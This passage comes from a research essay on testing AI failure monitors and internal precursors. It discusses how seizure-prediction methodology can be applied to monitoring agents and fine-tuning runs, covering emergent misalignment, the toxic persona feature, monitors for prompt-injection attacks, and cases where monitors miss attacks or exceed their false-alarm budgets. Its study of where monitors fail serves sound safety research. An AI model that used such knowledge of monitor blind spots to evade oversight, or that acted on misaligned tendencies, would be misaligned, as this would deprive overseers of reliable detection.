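An experiment by Gao illustrates the risk. After seeing the test results for a monitor that predicts refusals, Gao retrained it to concentrate on low false-alarm rates. With a threshold set for a 10% false-alarm budget, the retrained monitor caught 81.1% of refusals, up from 77.8%, although its AUROC fell. Gao labelled this exploratory. A similar variant for the 5% budget, which Gao froze separately, caught 57.4%, down from 71.9%.

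Problems sometimes arise after the test has begun. Gao planned 1,190 agent attempts for one test set, and 25 did not finish. Gao kept them in the record and did not rerun them, because replacing incomplete runs would be another way to select the data. Gao also changed how the code treated scores exactly equal to the threshold, disclosed the change, and confirmed that it altered no decision.

### How splitting by row leaks the task

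Suppose again that the 1,000 invented runs are ten attempts at each of 100 tasks. Each run has up to 100 steps, so a data file with one row per step may have up to 100,000 rows. If a program assigns rows to the discovery and test parts at random, nearly every run will have steps in both. Neighbouring steps have similar scores, so testing a probe on step 42 of a run is almost the same as testing it on step 41, which it may have been trained on.

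Assigning whole runs at random fixes that problem but still leaks information about the tasks between the two parts, because nearly every task will appear in both. If the parts are equal, the chance that all ten attempts at a task land in the same part is 1 in 512.

To see how much this can matter, suppose that all 50 failures come from ten of the tasks, each of which fails in five of its ten attempts. A probe learns nothing except which tasks failed in the discovery part. On the test part, it gives a high score to every attempt at those ten tasks, whether the attempt fails or succeeds. It ranks a failing run above the 900 successes on other tasks and ties with the 50 successes on the same ones, so its AUROC is

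(900 + ½ · 50) / 950 = 0.97.

If the researcher splits by task instead, the probe has never seen the test tasks and its AUROC is 0.5.

The same leak can occur in published data. Gao found that 207 of the 969 requests in the official test set for refusals also appeared in the training set. The overlap did little harm in this case, but nobody could have known that without checking. On the 762 new requests, the activation probe had an AUROC of 0.942, compared with 0.934 on the full set, and at the 5% threshold it caught 70.7% of refusals instead of 71.9%. A simple way to find overlap is to compare the text of every task across the parts, looking for near-copies as well as exact matches.

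### What happened in seizure prediction

Researchers who try to predict epileptic seizures have dealt with these problems for decades. They record the brain's electrical activity with electrodes (an electroencephalogram, or EEG), compute a score from it, and look for a change before each seizure. Litt and Echauz (2002), in *Prediction of epileptic seizures*, saw "mounting evidence" that seizures develop minutes to hours before the visible attack, rather than only seconds before, as neuroscientists had long believed.

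Some groups claimed to predict seizures at least 20 minutes ahead, and perhaps up to an hour and a half. Winterhalder, Maiwald and colleagues (2003), in *The seizure prediction characteristic*, pointed out that most evaluations had used a few short recordings from just before seizures. These evaluations included little or no recording from between seizures, so they couldn't show how often the score changed when no seizure followed. The researcher in the invented example left the same gap by plotting ten failures and no successes.

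Winterhalder and colleagues proposed a stricter test. After an alarm there is a short period in which a patient or device can react, and the seizure has to begin within a fixed window after that. The researcher also sets a maximum rate of false predictions. If that rate is F per hour and the window is W hours long, alarms at random times would "predict" a share of seizures equal to

1 − e^(−FW).

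Alarms at regular intervals would catch an even larger share of seizures, equal to FW up to a maximum of 1. With one false prediction per hour and a 50-minute window, random alarms catch 57% of seizures and regular ones 83%, without using the EEG. A method with a reported sensitivity of 80% under these conditions may therefore have no predictive power.

They then tested one of the published methods on 582 hours of recordings from inside the skull, covering 21 patients and 88 seizures. With a 30-minute window and between 1 and 3.6 false predictions a day, it predicted 21% to 42% of seizures. Random alarms would have predicted about 2% to 7%, so the method seemed to do better than chance, but it was still far from useful. Patients with this kind of epilepsy typically have about three seizures a month outside hospital. At that rate, a method that predicts 42% of seizures with 3.6 false predictions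 a day would give more than 80 false alarms for every correct one. Even the 42% may be too high, because the procedure adjusts a method's settings for the best sensitivity on the same data used to score it, without a similar adjustment for random alarms.

In *Seizure prediction: ready for a new era*, Kuhlmann, Lehnertz and colleagues recall that a highly influential review, evidently *Seizure prediction: the long and winding road* (Mormann, Andrzejak and colleagues, 2006), found insufficient evidence that seizures could be predicted. In *Seizure prediction: Any better than chance?* (2009), Andrzejak, Chicharro and colleagues wrote that later studies had not confirmed the early promise. Some algorithms beat chance in more rigorous tests, but not by enough for clinical use.

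They also questioned what "chance" should mean, since random alarms at a constant rate are only one possibility. Andrzejak had helped introduce an alternative in 2003 called seizure-time surrogates. The researcher keeps the score and its alarms unchanged but shuffles the intervals between seizures to create artificial seizure times. If the alarms predict the artificial seizures as well as the real ones, they carry no information about when seizures occur. The method needs a fair number of seizures, because a recording with four has only three intervals between them, which can be put in six orders. It also assumes that seizures don't affect the score, but an EEG can look different for some time after a seizure.

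A method can pass a test against one model of chance without being able to predict anything. Andrzejak, Zaveri and colleagues (2023), in *Seizure forecasting*, give the example of a predictor that issues warnings at random but always leaves a minimum gap between them. With enough data, a test would correctly find that the warnings don't follow the standard random model, which has no minimum gap, even though they are unrelated to when seizures occur. Andrzejak and colleagues recommend testing against several models of chance that make different assumptions.

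Better evidence came from implanted devices that record for months or years. According to the 2023 review, the first prospective human trial, about a decade earlier, showed that seizures could be forecast. In that trial, patients' reports of their seizures did not correlate significantly with the seizures the devices recorded, so a study based on diaries would have had the wrong onsets. In a later retrospective study, forecasts based on cycles lasting several days beat seizure-time surrogates in 66% of subjects.

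Even when a forecast beats chance, the share of events it catches should be compared with the share of time it spends in warning. In a study of a wristband sensor, forecasts were significantly better than chance in 43% of 69 patients. Among those patients, the device caught 75.6% of seizures, but warnings were active 43.7% of the time, and random warnings active for the same share of time would have caught roughly 44%. The 75.6% also comes only from patients in whom the method worked, so it overstates how well the method would do in a new patient.

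More recent work tends to report sensitivity, false alarms and comparisons with surrogates together. *A personalized and evolutionary algorithm for interpretable EEG epilepsy seizure prediction* keeps 40% of each patient's seizures for testing and compares the result with the result for shifted seizure times. It also corrects the false-alarm rate for the pause after each alarm, when the system can't raise another. If a system raises 12 false alarms in 24 hours and pauses for an hour after each, it could raise alarms during only 12 of those hours, so the rate is one per hour, not one every two hours.

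Surrogates are easy to use with agents. The researcher keeps the scores of all failing runs but swaps their onsets. For example, a run that failed at step 52 might receive an onset of step 31 from another run. Each run has to be long enough for the onset it receives. If the alarms come shortly before the swapped onsets as often as before the real ones, their timing gives no information about when a run fails. PREWARN's random monitor serves the same purpose as the random predictor, with each response as the unit.

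### False alarms over repeated opportunities

Seizure researchers usually count false alarms per hour, because a continuous recording has no natural number of points at which an alarm could go off. An agent's run divides into steps, which makes it easy to report a false-alarm rate per step that doesn't reflect how often someone using the monitor would see a false alarm.

Suppose a monitor raises a false alarm at 5% of the points where it reads the score. If a safe run has n such points and the alarms are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

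1 − (1 − 0.05)ⁿ.

| Opportunities in the run | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% |
| 5 | 22.6% |
| 10 | 40.1% |
| 20 | 64.2% |
| 100 | 99.4% |

To keep the chance of at least one false alarm across ten opportunities at 5%, the monitor could raise a false alarm at only about 0.5% of them. In practice, scores within a run are similar, so false alarms tend to cluster. Gao notes that if the false alarm rate at each opportunity is 5% and nothing is known about how the false alarms are related, the chance of at least one in ten opportunities could be anywhere from 5% to 50%. Two monitors with identical per-row results can therefore disturb very different numbers of users.

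The remedy is to set the threshold from the highest score in each safe unit, as PREWARN does with single responses. The unit should match how much a person has to review after an alarm. If they review a whole task, including any retries, the unit is the task.

The choice of unit can change the result a lot. In Gao's test of attacks hidden in the output of an agent's tools, each case consisted of ten attempts. At the threshold for 5% false alarms, the text reader caught 2 of the 38 cases that contained a successful attack. When Gao recalculated the threshold using only the first attempt in each case, it caught 5 of 14. The highest of ten safe scores is usually higher than a single one, which raises the threshold a successful attack has to exceed.

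### How many safe runs certify a threshold

A threshold that gives 5% false alarms on one set of safe runs may give more on the next, because the first set was only a sample. To guarantee a limit, such as 95% confidence that the true rate is no more than 5%, the researcher needs a minimum number of independent safe units.

Suppose there are m of them, and the researcher sets the threshold as cautiously as the data allow, at the highest score among the m. An alarm occurs only when a new score is higher. Let c be the score that 5% of all safe units would exceed. The threshold allows too many false alarms only if it is lower than c, and that happens only if all m units scored below c. Each does so with probability 0.95, so the chance of a bad threshold is 0.95ᵐ. Keeping this chance to 5% requires

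0.95ᵐ ≤ 0.05, or m ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.95 = 58.4.

The researcher therefore needs at least 59 safe units. For other budgets at the same confidence, the numbers are:

| False-alarm budget | Independent safe units needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

With more units, the researcher can use a lower threshold. Once there are 93, the second-highest score is acceptable for a 5% limit on false alarms. With 100 safe units, an ordinary 5% threshold would let five raise an alarm, but the certified threshold would let only one. Because it is higher, the certified threshold will miss more failures, and the calculation doesn't guarantee that it will catch any.

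In the invented example, the ten attempts at each task are not independent. The researcher could take one random successful attempt from each task, but certifying a threshold with a 5% budget would then take 59 of the 100 tasks. That would leave 41 tasks, with about 20 failures, for discovery and testing. A 10% budget would leave 71 tasks and about 35 failures. To keep the 5% budget and have more failures, the researcher would have to collect more tasks.

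### Gao's three levels of claim

Gao uses these ideas to separate three claims that researchers often run together. Each level requires everything in the one before it.

| Claim | What the researcher has to show | Settings that got no further |
|---|---|---|
| Representation accessibility | A probe fixed in advance ranks held-out cases well | Attacks on a tool-using agent; failures of a web agent |
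| Restricted predictive value | Activations improve on a capable text reader with the same information, by more than chance would explain | High-stakes requests; refusals |
| Alarm-policy validity | A threshold fixed on separate data keeps to the false-alarm budget and catches enough cases, in a large enough test | None |

However well an alarm predicts failure, its accuracy cannot establish the separate claim that acting on the alarm helps.

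Nothing reached the top level, partly because the threshold was high. Gao required each monitor to catch at least 80% of cases at both the 5% and the 10% budget. The combination of text and activations caught 64% and 74% on high-stakes requests, and 72% and 78% on refusals. The refusal monitor would therefore have met a 70% threshold. Gao says that 80% is not a universal standard. Gao had also looked at earlier results on both data sets before designing these tests.

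The results on attacks are harder to explain away. The agent, built on the open model Qwen2.5-7B, worked on tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark, and the monitors read its activations at the step after a tool returned the malicious instruction. One monitor, which averaged the activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.922 across individual attempts, but at its locked 5% threshold it caught none of the 38 cases with a successful attack.

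Both numbers can be true because the AUROC compares a successful attack with one safe attempt at a time. An attack raises an alarm only if it outscores nearly all the safe attempts, including the highest of up to ten in a case. A few safe attempts with very high scores hardly affect the AUROC, but they set the alarm threshold. If the cases are independent, detecting 0 out of 38 is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 9%.

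The two monitors that read the last token's activation, alone or together with the text, had a different problem. Gao set their thresholds on 100 safe cases, enough to use the fifth-highest score for a 10% false-alarm budget. On the 75 test cases, the activation monitor raised 14 false alarms (18.7%), and the combined monitor and the text reader each raised 15 (20.0%). If the test cases had come from the same distribution as those used to set the threshold, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would have been only 0.17%.

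The certificate was correct for the kind of case that produced it, but the test used other user tasks, where scores apparently ran higher. At the 5% budget, everything the monitors caught and both of the text reader's false alarms came from tasks in the messaging application Slack. An average rate across all tasks would have hidden this concentration.

For the web agent, Gao had only 23 independent safe units, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% threshold. Gao therefore could not certify any threshold, so the policy was never to raise an alarm. This gives a false-alarm rate of zero, but Gao reports it as an abstention, since a monitor that never raises an alarm has not controlled its false alarms in any useful sense.

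These tests cover one model in the agent experiments, one kind of attack and one web application, so they don't show that activation monitors generally fail. The attack test also had only 38 positive cases, fewer than the 40 Gao had required in advance, so Gao labels it as having too little data.

### What a small number of failures can establish

Safe runs are usually plentiful, so the number of failures limits how well a researcher can measure detection. Suppose the frozen rule catches 8 of 10 held-out failures in the invented example. The true detection rate could still be anywhere from about 44% to 97%, as with the 10 memorable failures, but the estimate is now an honest one, because these failures had no influence on the rule. More failures narrow the range slowly:

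| Caught | Range of true rates (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 44% to 97% |
| 20 of 25 | 59% to 93% |
| 40 of 50 | 66% to 90% |
| 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% |

If 5% of runs fail, it takes about 1,000 test runs to get 50 failures. Even a perfect score of 10 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate of 69%.

All these ranges assume that the failures are independent. If the 50 failures came from ten tasks, and the monitor tended to catch all or none of the failures on a task, the sample would be closer to ten independent observations than to 50. The researcher can allow for this by resampling whole tasks instead of runs when calculating the range.

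Comparing two monitors is even harder. If one catches 8 of 10 failures and another catches 6 of 10, they may differ on only two runs. The fairest way to compare them is to apply both to the same failures and count the runs on which they disagree.

### When failures are too rare to split

Setting the threshold requires only successful runs, so a researcher with few failures has to split them at most two ways, between discovery and testing. With 50 failures, the researcher might use 25 for each. With 10, neither part would be of much use, and the researcher would need another method.

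A researcher can take the signal from elsewhere and keep every failure for the test. Anthropic, for example, derived its "desperate" direction from short stories rather than from runs in which the model cheated. A researcher could also define the signal as an unusual departure from successful runs, which requires no failures. Neither signal will fit the failures as well as one built from them, but even ten unused failures can then provide an unbiased, if imprecise, test.

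The researcher can also produce more failures by running the agent more often on tasks it sometimes gets wrong. Failures are then more common than in normal use, so the researcher has to recalculate the share of correct alarms using the real failure rate. The kinds of failure may also change. A monitor that works on failures caused by hard tasks might miss rare failures on easy tasks, which may matter more because nobody expects them.

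Waiting for new runs is slower but gives the cleanest result. The researcher saves the frozen rule and its threshold, runs the rule silently on new work, and compares its alarms with later failures. Collecting 50 new failures takes about 1,000 runs at a failure rate of 5% and about 50,000 at 0.1%.

If none of this is possible, the researcher can use cross-validation. They divide the tasks into, say, five groups, run the whole search on four of them and test the result on the fifth, repeating this until each group has been left out once. Every failure is then used to test a rule that was built without it. As with a permutation test, the researcher has to repeat every choice in each round. If they pick the layer using all the data and cross-validate only the probe, the left-out tasks have already influenced the result.

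Cross-validation can show that a search of this kind tends to find something real, and it can keep a researcher from wasting a test set. Before testing the monitors on hidden attacks, Gao cross-validated them on the data used to build them. The text reader had an AUROC of 0.902, and adding activations lowered it to 0.888. This suggested that activations would not help, and on the test cases the combination caught no more attacks than the text reader alone.

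This procedure cannot replace new runs, however. The search may select a different layer in each of the five rounds, and the result then describes the search rather than any one signal. The researcher's own decisions, such as where to put the onset or to look for a jump at all, came from having seen all the runs, and no program can undo that. All five groups also share the same model, software and dates.

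### Repeating the test on new dates, models and benchmarks

A signal that holds on new tasks may still fail when conditions change, as Gao's thresholds did, and as PREWARN's probes partly did on unfamiliar sources of prompts. It makes sense to test first on new tasks, then on later dates, and finally on other models. Testing on later dates shows whether the signal holds with new versions of websites and tools. It also prevents a leak that a random split would miss, in which runs from the same day share a temporary fault and end up on both sides of the split.

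The researcher can't reuse the direction on a different model, because the same position in another network's activation has a different meaning. They can instead reuse the procedure that produced the direction, including how to choose the layer, without adjusting it. For example, Furuya and Tanimura settled on a formula with two models and then applied it to six others.

The number of repetitions can give a false impression of how much evidence there is. *How Language Models Fail* (Thoria, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) reports that its predictions held in 20 of 23 combinations of model and benchmark. Its measure, the model's uncertainty about each token, is an output and not an activation, but the question of what counts as a repetition is the same.

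They propose that reasoning fails in two ways. In "committed" failures, the model settles on a wrong approach early, and its uncertainty over the first part of the response predicts failure better than its uncertainty over the whole. In "persistent" failures, the uncertainty continues and the whole response is the better guide. For each combination, they trained a classifier on the whole response and on six shorter openings of between 128 and 2,048 tokens. They then calculated the difference

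Δ = PR-AUC(best opening) − PR-AUC(whole response),

where PR-AUC is a relative of the AUROC that gives more weight to how many alarms are correct. Δ should be positive for committed failures and negative for persistent ones. It was positive in all 14 combinations they classed as committed and negative in 6 of the 9 they classed as persistent. If each of the 23 had been an independent coin toss, 20 or more successes would have had a probability of 0.00024.

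They were not coin tosses, because Thoria and colleagues used Δ to decide which class a combination belonged to. A combination counted as committed only if Δ was positive, so the 14 successes out of 14 could not have come out otherwise. Choosing the best of six openings also favours a positive Δ. If none of them were really better than the whole response and the six results were independent, at least one would look better 98% of the time. (They overlap, so the true figure is lower.)

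The 23 results are not independent either. They come from 20 combinations of eight models and four benchmarks. Thoria and colleagues reached 23 by splitting one combination, a Gemma model on a set of mathematics problems, into four levels of difficulty. Without that split, the predictions held in 17 of 20 combinations, and the probability of getting at least 17 heads in 20 coin tosses is 0.0013. Eight of the 20 combinations involve three models from the Qwen family, and seven use the same 500 mathematics problems. If some of those problems reveal an early mistake in one model, they may do so in every model that attempts them.

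The exclusion rules could also have favoured the predictions. Thoria and colleagues excluded combinations with very high or very low failure rates if the AUROC was also below 0.55, so whether a combination was counted depended partly on how well the signal worked. They do report that adding back two combinations excluded for a different reason made little difference.

The cross-validation within each combination doesn't solve these problems, because it didn't cover the choice of opening or the classification. A stronger test would split each benchmark's questions in half, the same way for every model. One half would be used to choose the best opening and determine the type of failure, and the other to check whether Δ has the predicted sign. If the eight models count as independent, the probability that all of them would show the predicted sign by chance is 1 in 256. If only the four benchmarks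 count as independent, the probability is 1 in 16, which would not pass the usual 5% test.

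## Testing precursors when the series is a training run

A training run may go wrong only once, whereas an agent can fail fifty times in a week. When a failure develops during training, the series has one value per checkpoint, and the event to predict is usually a transition, in which the model acquires a new behaviour. One example is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes it misbehave on unrelated questions. An internal change that reliably came before the transition would let developers stop the run or inspect the data.

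### One run, one transition

A run with 200 checkpoints and 1,000 test prompts yields 200,000 scores but only one observation of the transition, because each checkpoint develops from the one before and all of them share the chance effects of a single seed. The seed is the number that determines the order of the data and any random starting weights. Getting another observation requires a new run with a different seed.

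The random seed can affect whether a model becomes misaligned during fine-tuning, and when. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, with two seeds each. They called a model misaligned if its answers were significantly worse after training on the insecure code. Two models were misaligned on both seeds and three on only one. In Qwen3-235B, the last checkpoint without a significant difference was at step 24 of 40 with one seed and at step 12 with the other. An internal jump at step 18 in both runs would have come before the transition in the first and after it in the second.

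The network also changes during a training run, whereas it stays fixed over a series of tokens. A probe fitted at the start of training may measure something else a thousand steps later. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes an attempt to prevent emergent misalignment by penalising selected internal features during fine-tuning. This worked for one pass through the data, but the misalignment returned with longer training. The features may have changed their meaning, although the evidence better supports the explanation that the model found other routes to the same behaviour. A researcher can check whether what a probe measures has changed by refitting it at a later checkpoint and comparing the two directions.

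### How many seeds a claim needs

Suppose a score jumps before the transition in every run. The strength of this evidence depends on how often an unrelated jump would also come first. If the transition happens three quarters of the way through training and an unrelated jump could fall anywhere, it will come first 75% of the time, and the chance that it does so in all of k runs is 0.75ᵏ. A narrower claim, fixed in advance, leaves less room for luck. If the jump has to fall in a particular tenth of the run, just before the transition, the chance is only 10%. To bring the probability of full agreement below 5%, the researcher needs this many runs:

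| Chance that an unrelated jump would count | Runs that must all agree |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2 |
| 25% | 3 |
| 50% | 5 |
| 75% | 11 |
| 90% | 29 |

One exception raises the number. At even odds, for example, 7 runs out of 8 would be needed instead of 5 out of 5.

Runs without the transition matter just as much, because almost any score moves during training. The best comparison is the same model trained for the same number of steps on a harmless version of the data. With four runs of each kind, a score that separates them perfectly has a permutation p-value of 1/70, or 0.014. That would be good evidence of an association, but weak evidence about the false-alarm rate. Even if none of ten comparison runs raises an alarm, the true rate could be as high as 26%. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 runs without an alarm, the same number needed to certify a threshold.

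A sensible minimum is therefore five to ten seeds that show the transition and about as many that don't. These runs support a claim about only one model and one kind of data, because every fine-tuning run starts from the same pretrained weights. A claim about language models in general also requires testing several models.

### How unequal precision creates a false lead

The usual way to test behaviour is to sample answers and count the bad ones. If 1% of a model's answers are bad, a sample of 100 will contain no bad ones 37% of the time. It takes 299 answers to reduce that chance to 5%. An internal score is much more sensitive to small changes, because every answer contributes a number averaged over many tokens.

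An invented training run shows what can go wrong. It has 20 checkpoints. The share of bad answers rises by half a percentage point at each one, from zero to 10%, and an internal score rises by 0.1 standard deviations at each one. Both start to rise at the same time, so neither leads. The researcher dates each change to the first checkpoint where it differs significantly from the original model. With 100 answers per checkpoint, the average score has to rise by 0.28 standard deviations, which it does at checkpoint 3. The number of bad answers has to reach six if the original model gave none, and the date when that typically happens depends on the size of the test:

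| Answers tested per checkpoint | Share of bad answers that gives six | Typical date | Apparent lead of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6% | Checkpoint 12 | 9 checkpoints |
| 500 | 1.2% | Checkpoint 3 | None |
| 2,000 | 0.3% | Checkpoint 1 | −2 checkpoints |

For the same model, the score seems to change well before the behaviour if we use 100 answers, but the behaviour seems to change first if we use 2,000.

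Schreiber and Goldstein's dates have the same weakness, because they set the last "safe" checkpoint by a significance test on 720 answers. If the difference grew in a straight line from the start of training, a test on four times as many answers would detect it after half as much training. Their finding that models had learned 93% of the coding task by the last safe checkpoint therefore depends partly on the number of answers tested. It also depends on the training data, since misalignment appeared after 39% of the task progress when they trained models on reckless medical advice.

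A researcher should measure behaviour as finely as the internals before comparing their dates, most simply by testing more answers. If none of n answers is bad, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, and the researcher should report that limit instead of zero. It is also better to compare when each series completes, say, half of its total change than when each becomes significant. The researcher can calculate the gap between these two times for each seed and use the spread between seeds as the uncertainty.

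Output probabilities can reveal changes too small to see in sampled answers. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, wrote down one bad and one good answer of similar length for each test question and computed

M = average of log p(bad answer) − average of log p(good answer),

where p is the probability that the model gives to the whole answer. M can rise long before the model writes a bad answer by itself.

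In Nadaf's tests on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, counting bad answers did not distinguish training on insecure code from training on the same code presented as teaching material, which was supposed to be harmless. With 400 answers per run, the rate of bad answers was 1.8% to 5.2% for the insecure version and 4.5% to 8.0% for the teaching version. A measure based on M did distinguish them. In 69% of 75 groups of prompts, the first training step on the insecure version raised M more than the first step on the teaching version did.

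However, a finer measure may not capture quite the same failure. Training on insecure code and training on ordinary chat both raised M on average, and a first step on ordinary chat pointed more strongly towards a higher M than a first step on insecure code did. M therefore needs comparison runs as much as an internal score does.

### Abrupt abilities and the choice of metric

Researchers have had a similar argument about the abilities of larger models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called abilities "emergent" if they are absent in smaller models but present in larger ones. In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the apparent jumps in ability might come from the metric. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their case, accuracy and exact match jump sharply while the probabilities of individual tokens improve smoothly.

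For example, suppose a test requires an exact match on a 20-token answer. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p²⁰. As p rises from 0.8 to 0.9, 0.95 and 0.98, the test score rises from 1% to 12%, 36% and 67%.

Some jumps remain even with a better metric. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) plots the performance of checkpoints on two multiple-choice benchmarks against training loss. Performance began to improve once the loss fell below a certain value, whether the measure was accuracy, the probability of the correct answer or the Brier score, which is the squared error of the predicted probabilities. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) suggests that whether a jump is real depends on the task and on how the model learns it.

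Someone looking for a precursor should therefore first check that the transition still looks sudden under a continuous metric. If it doesn't, the signal and the transition are both gradual changes on different scales, and there is no sudden event for the signal to precede.

The choice of scale can make an internal score seem to change before behaviour does, even when both are measured precisely. Suppose the score follows the log-odds of failure, log(p/(1 − p)), while the probability of failure, p, rises from 0.01% to 10%. The score is halfway through its rise when p is only 0.33%, and a test of 100 answers would still show no failures 72% of the time. If behaviour is also plotted as log-odds, it rises at the same time as the score.

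### Progress measures for grokking

The best evidence that a model's internals can change before its behaviour comes from grokking, in which a small network memorises its training examples, performs badly on new ones for a long time, and then quite suddenly gets them right. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied this in small transformers that learned modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. They found that the trained networks add by rotating around a circle, and they defined measures of how far this algorithm had formed.

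During training, the network first memorised the examples, then gradually built the general algorithm, and finally removed the memorised answers. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the algorithm grew during the long plateau, before behaviour visibly changed. A coarse test probably doesn't explain this delay, because the loss on new examples is a continuous measure and it also stayed high during the plateau.

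The drawback is that researchers usually derive such measures from the finished network, by finding out what it has learned and then looking for that mechanism in earlier checkpoints. To show that a measure can predict grokking, they would have to define it using runs from some seeds and then apply it unchanged to runs from new seeds. This is practical because networks this small take little compute to train.

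Later work has made a proper comparison easier. *Understanding AI from the Inside* credits Varma and colleagues (2023) with explaining grokking as a competition between memorising and general mechanisms, an account that correctly predicted two new effects. Liu and colleagues (2023) showed that changing the size of the initial weights can induce or eliminate grokking, so researchers can produce runs with and without it to compare. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) proposes measures that are harder to interpret but require no knowledge of the task's structure. They could be useful for language models, where nobody has a complete description of the mechanism behind a behaviour such as misalignment.

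### OpenAI's toxic persona feature

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025. The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf notes that Betley and colleagues found a rate of 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 that they had fixed in advance. The point in training at which a model seems to become misaligned will also depend on the questions.

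In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the internal changes behind emergent misalignment. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. A "toxic persona" feature, which responds to toxic speech by morally questionable characters, was active in every misaligned model they examined. They then trained models on mixtures of good and bad data. Its activation rose when only 5% of the data was bad, while the misalignment score was still 0%. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code.

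The axis is the share of bad data, not training time, and each point is a different model that has finished training on 6,000 examples. The result shows that the feature responds to smaller amounts of bad data than the misalignment test does. That could help developers screen a data set, but it doesn't show that the feature gives an early warning by rising first within a single training run.

Some of the gap may also arise because the two measurements differ in precision. The feature's score is an average over all the tokens of 44 test conversations, whereas an answer counts as misaligned only if a grader gives it 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. If the true rate of misaligned answers were 1%, sampling one answer to each of the 44 prompts would find none about 64% of the time, while sampling ten answers to each would find none only 1% of the time.

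Whether a change appears to come before the failure also depends on which test is used to detect the failure. On a broader set of 179 prompts, the model's tendency to write vulnerable code rose above its baseline at a smaller share of bad data than the other kinds of misbehaviour did. In a separate experiment, GPT-4o trained to cheat on coding tests scored 0% on the main misalignment test, although its toxic persona feature was elevated. Wang and colleagues call this suggestive evidence of an early warning. But the same model already did worse on tests of deception and of sabotaging oversight, so the feature may have reflected misbehaviour that the main test missed.

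One of their experiments tracked changes over training time as fine-tuning on good data reversed the misalignment. The feature and the misalignment score fell together, and neither clearly fell first.

The evidence that such features influence behaviour is much stronger. Wang and colleagues made GPT-4o misaligned by steering it along the toxic persona direction, and reduced misalignment in fine-tuned models by steering them in the opposite direction. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, did the same with individual features in four open models, reaching misalignment rates of up to 62%.

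Nadaf removed a small set of persona directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. But the intervention also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so it may have blocked training more broadly. None of these results show when the features change.

### The search for a phase transition

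Other work from 2025 looked for the moment of transition. Rao, Gong and colleagues report in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) that Turner and colleagues found a sharp internal change during fine-tuning with a very small adapter, a set of trainable weights added to a frozen model. Schreiber and Goldstein cite Arnold and Lörch as finding that alignment degrades last, after changes in style and persona have peaked.

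Rao and colleagues tried to reproduce the internal change in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They trained it on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again, and also in the opposite order. To detect a turn at step t, they calculated the cosine of the angle between

v(t − 5) − v(t) and v(t + 5) − v(t),

where v(t) holds the adapter's weights. The cosine is −1 if the weights are moving in a straight line and 1 if they double back. It spiked at about step 200 in the first phase, but the spike didn't line up with misalignment and didn't recur in the later phases.

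A spike in this measure is ambiguous. Independent noise around a fixed point gives an average of about 0.5, so the cosine can rise just because learning has slowed and noise makes up more of the movement. Rao and colleagues left out very small movements, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

The replication is too limited to settle the question. It used one model, and Rao and colleagues don't report repeating the runs with other seeds. They tested behaviour only at every 25th checkpoint, so they could date the spike much more precisely than the misalignment. And the misalignment curve they cite for comparison came from a larger adapter than the spike did. Their results give good reason to doubt that the spike is a general marker of misalignment, but they don't rule out a transition in the original runs.

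Rao and colleagues found that answer length was an important confounder. At first, a few safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment permanently, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, the model could become misaligned again.

### A monitor for checkpoints

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. Before fine-tuning, they extracted directions for seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. Every ten training steps, they gave the model 115 neutral prompts and measured how far its average activation had moved along each direction. They used 48 runs to train a regression that estimates the current share of misaligned answers from these seven measurements. The monitor raises an alarm when the estimate exceeds 6%.

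They then tested it on 36 new runs, covering four models, three new data sets and three seeds. It missed 1.8% of the checkpoints whose measured misalignment was above 6% and flagged 2.0% of the others. In 20 of the 24 runs that became dangerous, the alarm came at or before the first checkpoint above the limit.

"At or before" combines detections with early warnings, but the other figures show roughly how many of each there were. Of the 468 checkpoints, 217 were above the limit and the other 251 counted as safe. Any alarm before the crossing falls on a safe checkpoint, and 2.0% of 251 is about five. So if all the figures describe the same version of the monitor, at most about five runs had an early warning, and at least 15 of the 20 alarms came at the crossing.

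This is expected from the design, because the regression estimates how misaligned the model is now. Even a perfect version would never raise an alarm early. It can still be useful as a low-compute check that helps developers decide when to run a full behavioural test, which is how Nghiem and colleagues present it.

The 468 checkpoints also come from only 36 runs. The 12 runs that stayed safe all used the same data set of number sequences, so they provide little evidence about false alarms on other harmless data. Two Llama runs had moved equally far along the main direction of movement, but one gave 4.0% misaligned answers and the other 29.2%. The monitor had to use all seven traits to tell them apart.

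A signal may also depend on the training method. In the Qwen2.5 experiments reported in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), training an adapter on insecure code moved the activations towards a misalignment direction, but training all the weights moved them away from it across four seeds, whether the code was secure or not. Nghiem and colleagues found that when all the weights were trained, the size of the movement levelled off by step 10 and no longer showed how far misalignment had progressed. A monitor calibrated on one training method therefore needs new calibration runs for another.

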